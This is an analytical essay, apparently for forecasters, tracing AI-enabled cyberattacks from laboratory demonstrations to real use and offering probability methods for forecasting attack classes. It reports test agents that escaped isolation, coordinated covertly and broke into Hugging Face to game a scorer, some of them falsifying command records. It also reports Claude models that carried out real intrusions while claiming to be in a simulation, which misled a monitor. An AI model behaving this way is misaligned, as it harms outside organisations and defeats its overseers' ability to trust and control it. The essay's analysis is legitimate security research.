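The coding skill that makes a language model worth copying also lets it find mistakes in other people's code and use them to break in. The AI system is then the attacker instead of the target. Researchers demonstrated this in April 2024 with an agent that exploited known software flaws. By September 2025, a group of spies was using an agent to do most of the work in a real hacking campaign. In July 2026, hundreds of agents broke into a company that no human had told them to attack.

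The definition of exploitation in the wild requires someone acting for their own ends, and the July case does not fit it because nobody wanted the company hacked. Forecasters should treat such break-ins separately from attacks that people direct, because different factors affect how likely each is.

### From 15 flaws to thousands

In a small 2024 demonstration, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities, and it exploited 13 of them, or 87%. The agent took only 91 lines of code, and no other model in the test exploited any of the vulnerabilities (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026, *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*).

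With so few flaws, the true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 60% to 98%. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only one flaw in 15. The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that exploits for most of the flaws were already public and that the agent could search the web, so it may have found them instead of devising them. Results also vary greatly with the choice of flaws. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives 12.5% as the best result on CVE-bench, a different set of real vulnerabilities.

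Later work on real software has made most of these objections out of date. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 7 November 2026 and rated each system by how much of the work the system left to a human. At level A2, the system carries out steps that a human specifies. At A3 it plans and runs the task but may need help, at A4 it finishes the task without help on a target it is given, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets. A system gets a level only if most of its results hold up, and an "expert" rating only if about nine in ten do.

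In 2024 most systems were at A2. XBOW, a commercial agent, reached A4 around June 2025, when companies that pay outsiders for bug reports judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine. Another agent matched expert accuracy that August. In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, matched expert accuracy on code that specialists had searched for years. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed.

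Lbath and colleagues also measured how long others took to catch up with the first system at A4. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.

| Task and accuracy | Months to a public system | Months to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws, most results correct | 5.0 (2.8 to 9.9) | 9.9 (7.8 to 15.9) |
| Proving flaws real, most results correct | 2.3 (0.1 to 9.9) | 9.9 (7.8 to 10.6) |
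| Finding flaws, expert | 8.9 (0.2 to 9.7) | 13.7 (at least 5.0) |
| Proving flaws real, expert | 8.9 (0.2 to 9.7) | 13.7 (at least 5.0) |

The ranges show how the delays change if the earliest source at either end is left out. The 8.9-month delay for expert work could shrink to about a week, so it deserves little weight. The delays are upper limits because they end at the first documented use, and a model may have had the skill earlier. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 came out four months after partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. No one can cut off a criminal's access to a downloaded model. A forecaster can reasonably expect a restricted model's hacking skill to be available to anyone within four to 14 months.

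The review has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, it stops at the proof that a flaw is real, while an attacker also has to move through the victim's network, find something valuable and get it out. Second, AI agents did most of the scoring. When two of the researchers first redid the 16 most recent ratings themselves, they agreed with the agents on only ten. They then tightened the rules and checked every step by hand, and agreement on the highest levels rose to 15 of 16.

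### From asking a chatbot to delegating a campaign

Attackers began by asking chatbots for help. In 2024, as Saito and colleagues note, Microsoft reported that Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence unit, had used language models to research satellite communications and radar and to write scripts. The group could have done the same work more slowly with a search engine and a programming manual.

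Malware that calls an AI model appeared in 2025. That July, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, a program that gets commands from an Alibaba model and runs them on the victim's machine. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to the same Russian unit. A month later, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Treating ESET's announcement as the start of criminal use would have meant counting a laboratory demonstration (stage 1) as a real attempt (stage 3).

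Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 companies and governments and automated up to 80% to 90% of the work, according to The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again*. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack run predominantly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported. A handful of the intrusions succeeded, although Claude sometimes invented results, which the operators had to check. The lag from the 2024 demonstration (stage 1) to success with harm (stage 4) was about 17 months, partly because the attackers used a model that was already commercially available and did not have to build this expensive component themselves.

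Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's account, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, which summarises a commentary by the consultancy Thoughtworks. One complaint was that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other companies could look for on their own networks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing how capable its model is, and outsiders cannot check the 80% to 90% figure.

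Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is easier to check. It covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and it includes technical traces of a Russian espionage group. Microsoft had already described one of that group's methods in July, which supports Anthropic's claim that the operation took place, but not its estimate of how much of the work Claude did.

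In most of these operations, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The Russian group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer detected it. An affiliate of the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic writes that every class of attacker it investigated now works this way. If this is right, AI-run hacking has probably reached routine use (stage 5). However, Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and it can see only its own customers.

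### Faster attacks and additional attacks

Attacks that nobody would have attempted without AI are a more serious concern than attacks that AI only speeds up, which may do no more harm than before. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of skilled attackers, not of vulnerable targets, used to limit the number of break-ins. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many businesses without such a policy were safe because attacking them was not worth an expert's time.

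An invented example shows how this protection can disappear. Suppose an attack takes 40 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour and succeeds one time in ten. A successful attack would yield $200,000 from a large company and $20,000 from a small one. An agent then does 85% of the work and adds $200 in computing costs.

| Invented example | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected takings | $20,000 | $2,000 |
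| Cost without AI | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Net gain without AI | $16,000 | −$2,000 |
| Cost with AI | $800 | $800 |
| Net gain with AI | $19,200 | $1,200 |

Without AI, the attacker would still have attacked the large company, though more slowly and at greater cost, but would not have attacked the small one. Each attack also takes six hours of human work instead of 40, so the attacker has time for more attacks of both kinds. Zhuo and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that usually fails can still be profitable when each attempt costs almost nothing.

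The public cases are mostly of the first kind. Russian spies and ShinyHunters were breaking into organisations long before they had agents. Anthropic describes a better candidate for the second kind, in which a politically motivated hacker with stolen access to AI models kept up a campaign against several victims. The company judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible, but it is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A count of attacks on small organisations that hackers used to ignore would be stronger evidence, but none is available.

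Public records so far show little change. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to listing stayed between two and five days every year from 2022 to 2026. Public exploit code did not appear sooner. They found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents, although laboratory agents can turn a published fix into an exploit within hours. They conclude that either defenders have kept up, or attackers do not yet use agents at scale or in ways that the catalogues record.

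The last possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets. CISA's list records only that somebody has exploited a flaw, so the median would not change if AI helped a hundred gangs exploit it instead of one. A break-in with a stolen password may not involve a CVE, and both the Russian group and the ShinyHunters affiliates relied heavily on phishing or stolen credentials. The records are good evidence that AI has not yet made the first attack on a typical serious flaw come sooner, but they provide very little evidence about the number of victims.

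### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards and intended each to work alone.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran commands on its servers and copied private data until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI's security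 alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

The agents mainly hoped to learn on Hugging Face how to deceive the scoring program, not to find answers to the exercises. They had already worked out how to produce any flag, but they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

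Many of the exercises may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on the message board. METR found that agents often noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. Some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the other agents.

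At least 7% of the transcripts contained a falsified record of a command. METR found only small tests of falsification, though more thorough falsification would have been harder to spot. The agents' reasoning about these tests always concerned the automatic scorer, never human investigators. The three investigators also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The number of agents and the course of the attack are well documented, but the agents' motives are less certain.

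Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May during a training run, and agents had reached the internet by the end of the month. One internal team noticed, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand the messages.

### Claude and the imaginary simulation

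OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led to similar discoveries elsewhere. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. In each test, Claude was given a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

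Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name resembled the fictional target's. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

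In July Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to operational mistakes, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same evidence without the preceding events. Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued its task recklessly. It found no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide anything.

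This account is more convincing than the first because it rests on experiments as well as on what the model wrote. It also exposes a problem for monitoring. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's statements about a simulation misled it too.

### Risk without a human attacker

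The attacker's inequality cannot explain these cases, because no one stood to gain money from them and the threat of arrest would not have deterred an agent. The likelihood of such break-ins depends instead on how capable the agents are, how many are running, what they can access and what their training rewarded.

Numbers matter most when agents can share what they find. Suppose that a break-in takes three steps and that each agent has a 1% chance of working out any given step. If 1,000 agents work alone, the chance that at least one completes all three is

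1 − (1 − 0.01³)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

If they share every discovery, only one agent has to solve each step, and the chance becomes

(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)³ ≈ 99.99%.

Real agents are not independent, and a shared discovery may not help every agent. Still, the example shows why testing one agent at a time can badly underestimate what a thousand agents sharing a message board will do.

The Claude cases show most clearly why reach matters. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Agents can also get internet access in other ways. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

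Anthropic's searches give a rough estimate of how often such incidents occur. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. With only three cases, the true rate could be between about one in 230,000 and one in 16,000. The fourth incident was in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious, but the initial scan in that search flagged only 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. A forecaster should count only the runs in which an agent could have got out, and should expect the rate to change as companies improve their isolation and their models.

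More capable models do not always behave worse. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

The evidence on whether training causes such behaviour is mixed. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. It thinks training may have rewarded the probing. Anthropic looked for a similar cause of Claude's biased reasoning and did not find one, as the behaviour appeared in training but did not increase. Neither company has published the most informative experiment,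 which would be to train the same model with and without the suspect exercises and compare how often it breaks out.

### What earlier findings had suggested

Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems exploit loopholes in how they are scored. OpenAI recalls a program that learned to circle in a boat-racing game, repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) noted many cases of cheating by GPT-5. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues warned that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. By July, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had also seen Mythos Preview search a computer's running programs for users' credentials.

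Someone who had followed this work could have predicted that an agent would eventually leave its test environment to get a better score, but the details were much harder to foresee. No known published forecast described hundreds of agents with different tasks giving up their own chances to help one another, or an attack on an outside company over a check that did not exist. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

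OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions, and Anthropic first said that Claude had believed in the simulation. Both explanations were wrong, and the companies changed them within two months. A forecasting question about such incidents should therefore depend on what an agent did, such as entering an outside organisation's systems without permission, and not on why it did so. It should also allow time for late discoveries, since Anthropic did not find the January case until August.

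## How the cases compare and what the records miss

Hacking agents went from a laboratory test to a real espionage campaign in about 17 months. Researchers have been computing adversarial examples since at least 2013, yet nobody has confirmed that a criminal has used one against a filter. The table compares six attack classes as they stood in early December 2026. A question mark means the date is disputed or may be off by a year or more. The table omits ordinary software vulnerabilities because their dates apply to individual flaws, not to a class.

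| | Computed evasion of filters | Patches and altered signs | Prompt injection | Model copying | Poisoned web data | Hacking agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: laboratory | 2013 or earlier | 2016 | September 2022 | 2016 or earlier | 2023 or earlier | April 2024 |
| Stage 2: deployed product | 2020? | 2019 | February 2023 | 2016 | No clear case | June 2025? |
| Stage 3: real attempt | None confirmed | By hand from 2019; none confirmed with computed patterns | July 2025 or earlier | Late 2024 or earlier | 2024? | July to September 2025 |
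| Stage 4: success with harm | None confirmed | None confirmed | February 2026 | Early 2025? | None confirmed | September 2025 |
| Stage 5: routine use | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached for theft | Early 2026? | Not reached | 2026? |
| Lag, stage 1 to 3 | 13 years so far | 10 years so far | Up to 34 months | About 8 years | About 1 year? | 15 to 17 months |
| Lag, stage 3 to 5 | None yet | None yet | 17 months so far | Just over a year? | 2 years so far | About a year? |
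| Payoff | Passwords, spam income | Small for criminals, large for armies | Large if the agent controls money or credentials | Large | Small or hard to sell | Large |
| Cheapest alternative | Blurring a logo | Covering the sign | Deceiving a person | Years of research | Poisoning search results | Scarce human experts |
| Exposed systems | Most email accounts | Most new cars | Few useful agents before 2026 | A few leading models | A few leading models | Nearly every network |
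| Repair | One trick at a time | Retraining | One product at a time | Closing accounts | Filtering, or retraining | One flaw at a time |
| Visible to victims | Rarely | After a crash | Money yes, data often no | Yes, in request records | Hardly ever | The break-in yes, the AI often no |

The lags in the first two columns cover only computed attacks. Handmade attacks would have a negative lag, because phishers were blurring logos and an artist was designing face paint to thwart cameras before there was any research to copy. Some stage 1 dates also depend on what one counts. Academics were warning about attacks on machine learning by about 2004, and counting from then would add nine years to the first lag.

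### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The cases differ most clearly in whether the attack takes less money or effort than the attacker's other ways of getting the same thing. Adding a hidden sentence to a fraudulent invoice takes almost no effort. Copying a model is far cheaper than developing one, and an agent is cheaper than a team of skilled hackers. In the three classes without confirmed harm, attackers have an easier alternative. The size of the payoff matters less, since a phishing page that gets past a filter earns the same money whether its maker used computation to alter the image or blurred it by hand.

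Success in the laboratory does not distinguish attacks that have been exploited in the real world from those that have not. Stickers on stop signs and small numbers of poisoned documents both worked well in tests, but neither method has a confirmed victim. The amount of research does not distinguish them either. The Next Web's *Adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb, but no one cares* (2021) counted about 1,100 new papers on adversarial examples and attacks in 2020, but found no mention of such attacks in GitHub's security advisories or in the reports on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for bug reports. Nor does the number of exposed systems explain the difference, because most new cars can read signs while only a few companies have a model worth copying. Difficulty of repair cannot explain it either, because vendors have no general repair for any of the six classes.

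With only six cases, a feature can match the outcomes by chance. A yes-or-no feature unrelated to harm and as random as a coin toss would have a 1-in-32 chance of separating the three harmful classes from the other three, in one direction or the other. Someone who tried a dozen such features would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one that separates them perfectly. The cost of the alternative deserves more trust than a feature found that way because Florêncio, Herley, Allodi and others developed the argument from different crimes, years before most of these cases.

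Differences in visibility could also explain the pattern, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. Stolen money, break-ins and millions of suspicious requests tend to get noticed, whereas a well-made backdoor or a perfect adversarial example does not. Harm has been confirmed in the classes of attack where it could be detected, except for patches, which have no confirmed harm even though a crash would attract investigators. Some of the apparent difference in how much attacks are used may therefore be a difference in detection.

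### Two rules and the cases that break them

Whether a target holds money or credentials is a simpler signal than relative cost, but it doesn't reliably predict which attacks spread. It fits prompt injection well, since the first confirmed thefts involved Cline's publishing credentials and a cryptocurrency wallet. It fits model copying worst, because a chatbot that answers questions holds neither money nor useful credentials. Yet apart from hacking agents, copying is the class with the strongest case for being in routine use. Broadening the signal to anything valuable, including the model's own abilities, would cover copying. But it would also predict criminal attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot well before 2026, because Copilot could read company files, and nobody has found such attacks.

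The rule works better if it is limited to prompt injection. A forecaster can track how many agents can make payments or publish software without approval, but that number is of little use for forecasting copying or poisoning attacks.

The other possibility is that attacks spread once somebody packages them as a tool. Computed evasion fits this pattern worst. By January 2021, as The Next Web noted, IBM was already offering the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library for testing models against adversarial attacks, but nearly six years later there is still no confirmed criminal use against a filter. Prompt injection also fits badly, because the attacks on Cline and Grok came months before Proofpoint reported subscriptions to injection tools on criminal forums. However, the tools may have been on sale for some time before anyone reported them.

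A defender of the rule can fairly reply that a library for researchers is not a criminal's tool, since it does not come ready to beat a particular mail filter. This distinction makes the rule more plausible but less useful, because developers build ready-made criminal kits only when enough buyers seem likely to pay for them. The appearance of a kit is therefore partly a sign of existing demand. It would still give warning of the move from stage 4 to stage 5, which is when a shared market matters most.

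### Who reports an attack

The AI Incident Database is the obvious source of cases. Journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents, which include discrimination and misinformation as well as security failures, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a 2025 study of AI vendors' disclosure policies. By March 2026 the database had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). That is about four reports per incident, as one would expect of a collection that depends on public attention. A filter that passes a few more phishing pages than usual is less newsworthy than a chatbot that insults customers, which may be one reason why a search by Apruzzese and colleagues found only two results for "evasion".

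An entry also does not prove that harm occurred, because the database defines an incident as an *alleged* harm or near-harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names reporting bias as a key limitation of studies built on such databases and notes that the main databases each define an incident differently. These databases are good for finding examples of an attack, but a rise in their totals may only reflect more press interest.

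Companies that investigate attacks see cases that no journalist hears about, but only among their own customers. Much of the evidence on hacking agents comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a year of attacks that the company had investigated, based on 832 banned accounts according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Such records miss attackers who run downloaded models on their own computers, because they have no account to ban. As downloadable models improve, the companies' records could show fewer attacks while the real number rises. Bengio and colleagues also rely on AI companies' security analyses for evidence of AI in real cyberattacks, and say that systematic data on AI-enabled crime remain limited.

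Security firms have another reason to report attacks, because they sell the protection. When MITRE accepted a case study from Trend Micro, the company told readers that only 31 had been accepted since 2020 and that its own stood out. The case study may still be accurate, but firms have more to gain from publishing a frightening discovery than a search that found nothing, and forecasters need both kinds of result.

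Victims can report only what they notice, and this can reverse the apparent order of the cases. Suppose companies disclose half of all thefts of money through prompt injection, but only one in 50 thefts of documents. If the public record showed five thefts of money and one of documents, the true numbers would be about 10 and 50. The record would seem to support the theory that attackers waited until agents controlled money, but the theory would be wrong. Nobody knows the real disclosure rates. In October 2026, ATT&CK, the sister catalogue of MITRE ATLAS for ordinary hacking, added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, which suggests that searching only AI databases will miss some relevant cases.

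### The ransomware that came from a university

Records also contain attacks that never happened. One example is PromptLock, a university prototype that ESET (2025) announced as ransomware on 27 August 2025. The program used a freely available language model to write scripts on the victim's machine and decide whether to steal or encrypt files. ESET's announcement also called it a proof of concept.

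During routine testing, Md Raz and his colleagues at New York University uploaded the program, which they called Ransomware 3.0, to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many malware scanners. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they did not clearly mark it as academic work, and that ESET thought malicious developers had made it. Labeling it a "proof of concept" would not have corrected this impression, since criminals build prototypes too. The program does not work outside the laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

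ESET added a correction on 3 September but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible if "ransomware" describes what a program is designed to do. A forecasting question on whether anyone would "discover AI-powered ransomware" in 2025 could therefore have resolved as yes without any attacker or victim. The OECD's incident monitor also has an entry for the prototype, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). Its summary correctly states that nobody deployed the prototype maliciously, but a simple count of entries would still include it.

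The mistake was easy to make because a file on VirusTotal shows that somebody wrote and uploaded a program, not that anyone used it in an attack. Security teams routinely upload test files there. Scans for planted prompt injections have a similar problem, since they also pick up articles that quote injections. ESET's general warning was reasonable, and Google's analysts later saw malware that uses language models deployed in real attacks, as NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* recounts.

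### A fairer count of attack classes

Three of the six classes in the table have probably caused harm, if copying counts as harm. The share among all attack classes is probably lower, because people mostly write about classes that have a large literature, a spectacular demonstration or a known victim. If classes with known harm are four times as likely as others to become well known, a sample in which half have caused harm corresponds to a true share of 20%. If they are ten times as likely, the true share is 9%.

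A better denominator would come from a list that includes obscure attacks. MITRE ATLAS is the best-known candidate, but it has grown quickly. The figures below come from MITRE (2021), MITRE ATLAS's September 2025 notes and CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS*.

| Release | Techniques | Including sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 47 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 112 | 33 |
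| May 2026 | About 101 | About 170 | 57 |

The number of techniques rose by half in the last eight months of that period, partly because there are new kinds of AI system and partly because more people are looking for ways to attack them. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the growth to a project with banks, security firms and other companies, and say the catalogue is now released monthly. Any share of techniques calculated from it will therefore change from release to release, and attackers have had little time to use the newest ones.

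Some of the case studies are exercises or demonstrations rather than crimes. CyberDefenders calls them "real attacks on real systems", but its first example is an exercise in which Microsoft's own staff attacked an internal model. CTID (2024), the MITRE centre that works on the catalogue with companies, more carefully describes a mixture of real attacks and realistic exercises. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an unofficial copy of one entry, labels prompt injection "realized", but the only case study it shows is a demonstration by the security firm Zenity against an agent it had built itself. That demonstration does not support the label, although the thefts of 2026 show that it is correct.

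A technique is also much narrower than an attack class. The data file for release 2026.07 (MITRE, 2026) has separate entries for reading a target's journal papers ("feasible"), its preprints ("demonstrated") and its technical blogs ("feasible"), though a criminal can read all three. It labels acquiring public models or data "realized". A tally of these labels would mainly show which preparatory steps somebody has documented.

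The share of AI-specific techniques with confirmed malicious use can still be roughly estimated. Of the eight well-known cases that Raff and colleagues examined, two involved someone who meant harm. Applying that share to the 57 case studies gives about 14 malicious ones. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies 33 ordinary hacking techniques with explicit counterparts in ATLAS, and removing those from the 170 entries leaves at most 137 that are specific to AI. If each malicious case adds two such techniques that no other malicious case used, 28 of the 137, or about 20%, have confirmed malicious use.

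That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three. A sample of eight is compatible with anything from 2 to 37 malicious case studies, which would put the share between 3% and 54%. The eight were also famous, and most predate today's agents. The figure of two techniques per case is a guess. The result matches the 20% above only because the effect of fame was set at four, so the two figures do not confirm each other.

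Even when attacks are grouped into broader classes, the share that has reached real-world use depends on what counts. CyberDefenders lists five main attacks on models: poisoning, evasion, extraction (copying the model), prompt injection and inversion (recovering training data from a model's answers). If handmade methods count, Tay is a case of poisoning and blurred logos are a case of evasion, so real attackers have used four of the five, or 80%. If only the methods that researchers study count, and the harm has to be confirmed, prompt injection is the one clear case and extraction is a disputed second, so the share is 20% to 40%.

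Looking only at well-known attacks can miss fast cases as well as slow ones. In September 2025 MITRE ATLAS added a technique for poisoning an agent's memory, in which an attacker plants text that the agent saves and acts on in later sessions. According to ai-era's *MITRE ATLAS*, an unofficial wiki, Microsoft confirmed its use in the wild in February 2026, five months later. This report is second-hand, and the technique may be older than its entry. If the report is right, one of the quickest moves from catalogue to real-world use involved an attack little known outside the field.

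## Making and scoring a forecast

A forecaster who came across agent memory poisoning in September 2025 would have had almost no history to go on, but could have started from the rough estimate that about one AI attack technique in five ends up in malicious use. The full procedure has seven steps.

1. Write down the stage, the target, the date and the source that will decide the answer.
2. Choose comparison cases, if possible before looking up how they turned out.
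3. Turn those cases into a starting probability.
4. Adjust it for what attackers stand to gain, how many systems are exposed, what the attack costs and whether anyone sells a tool for it.
5. Allow for the delay between an attack and its appearance in the chosen source.
6. Record the probability, the date and the reasons.
7. Score the forecast once the deadline has passed.

For a single CVE, EPSS already gives a 30-day probability of exploitation, so the procedure is mainly useful for attack classes. The choice of comparison cases needs the most care, because using only famous attacks raises the starting share from 20% to about 50%.

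### From a share to a dated probability

Let *p* be the share of comparable attack classes that anyone ever exploits, and let *G*(*t*) be the share of those that attackers exploit within *t* years of the laboratory demonstration. The chance that attackers exploit a new class within *t* years is then

*p* × *G*(*t*).

Years of silence lower the chance, because an attack that nobody has used for a long time looks more and more like one that nobody ever will. If there has been no exploitation by year *s*, the chance of it in the next *h* years is

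*p*[*G*(*s* + *h*) − *G*(*s*)] / [1 − *pG*(*s*)].

The numerator is the chance, judged at the start, that exploitation falls within those *h* years. The denominator is the chance of reaching year *s* without exploitation. By the same reasoning, after *s* years without exploitation, the chance that attackers will *ever* exploit the class falls to *p*[1 − *G*(*s*)] / [1 − *pG*(*s*)].

Of the six attack classes compared, the three with known harm took about 17 months, 41 months and nine years to get from the laboratory to success with harm, though the nine-year case (model copying) is disputed. If half of all exploited classes get there within four years, half of the rest within the next four, and so on, then the share that get there within *t* years is *G*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/4).

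| Years without exploitation | Next two years, *p* = 50% | Ever, *p* = 50% | Next two years, *p* = 20% | Ever, *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 33% | 3% | 11% |
| 9 | 5% | 17% | 1.5% | 5% |

Three lags are very little data to base a curve on, and right truncation biases them short. This affects near-term forecasts less than long-term ones. If the median lag were ten years instead of four, a class with a *p* of 50% that had gone nine years without exploitation would still have about a 5% chance of being exploited in the next two years. Its chance of ever being exploited would double, from 17% to 35%.

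### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays at *λ* per year, the chance of at least one event in *h* years is 1 − *e*^(−*λh*). If the rate changes, *λh* becomes the sum of the rate over the period.

Adjustments for payoff, exposure, cost and tools should multiply the hazard rather than the probability, because multiplying a probability can push it above 100%. The four adjustments also overlap. For example, a new criminal kit lowers the cost of an attack, so a forecaster who doubles the hazard for the kit and again for the lower cost counts the same change twice.

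A constant hazard means the same chance of an attack every year, which is wrong when the number of targets is growing. Suppose the number of exposed systems has doubled every year for nine years. Those nine years together contain only about two years' worth of exposure at the latest year's level (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If the doubling continues, the next two years will contain six years' worth (2 + 4), so nine years without an attack would be weak evidence about the next two.

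### First example: a patch attack on the road

A question about adversarial patches might read:

> Between 5 December 2026 and 5 December 2028, will a court, a police force or a government safety agency confirm that a criminal misled a vehicle's vision model with a printed pattern or an altered sign, and that this injured someone or damaged a vehicle?

No case has been publicly confirmed in the roughly nine years since the first printed patch. The yearly rate could still be above zero, since an event with a 5% chance each year will probably not happen in any given nine years.

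A standard way to handle this is to begin with a spread of possible yearly rates, called a prior, and give more weight to the rates that fit the record. The gamma distribution makes the arithmetic easy. In Gamma(*a*, *b*), *a* works like a number of events already seen and *b* like a number of years already watched. After *k* events in *T* years, the distribution becomes Gamma(*a* + *k*, *b* + *T*), and the chance of at least one event in the next *h* years is

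1 − [(*b* + *T*) / (*b* + *T* + *h*)]^(*a* + *k*).

After nine years with no events, a Gamma(0.5, 0) prior gives a probability of 1 − (9/11)^0.5, or about 10%, of at least one event in the next two years. Changing only the prior to Gamma(1, 0) nearly doubles the probability, to 1 − 9/11, or about 18%. The first prior favours rates near zero, while the second treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. Both are commonly used, and nine years without an event cannot settle which is better.

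| Assumption | Gamma(0.5, 0) | Gamma(1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No case in nine years | 10% | 18% |
| One earlier case comes to light | 26% | 33% |
| No case, but wider deployment doubles the hazard | 17% | 31% |
| No case, and exposure doubles every year | 50% | 75% |

In the second row, *k* is 1 instead of 0. In the third, each future year counts as two, so *h* is 4. The last row uses the two past and six future years of exposure worked out above. It would suit a fleet of driverless taxis that grew that fast, if attackers' interest grew with it, but not ordinary sign-reading cars, which most big brands were already selling in 2023.

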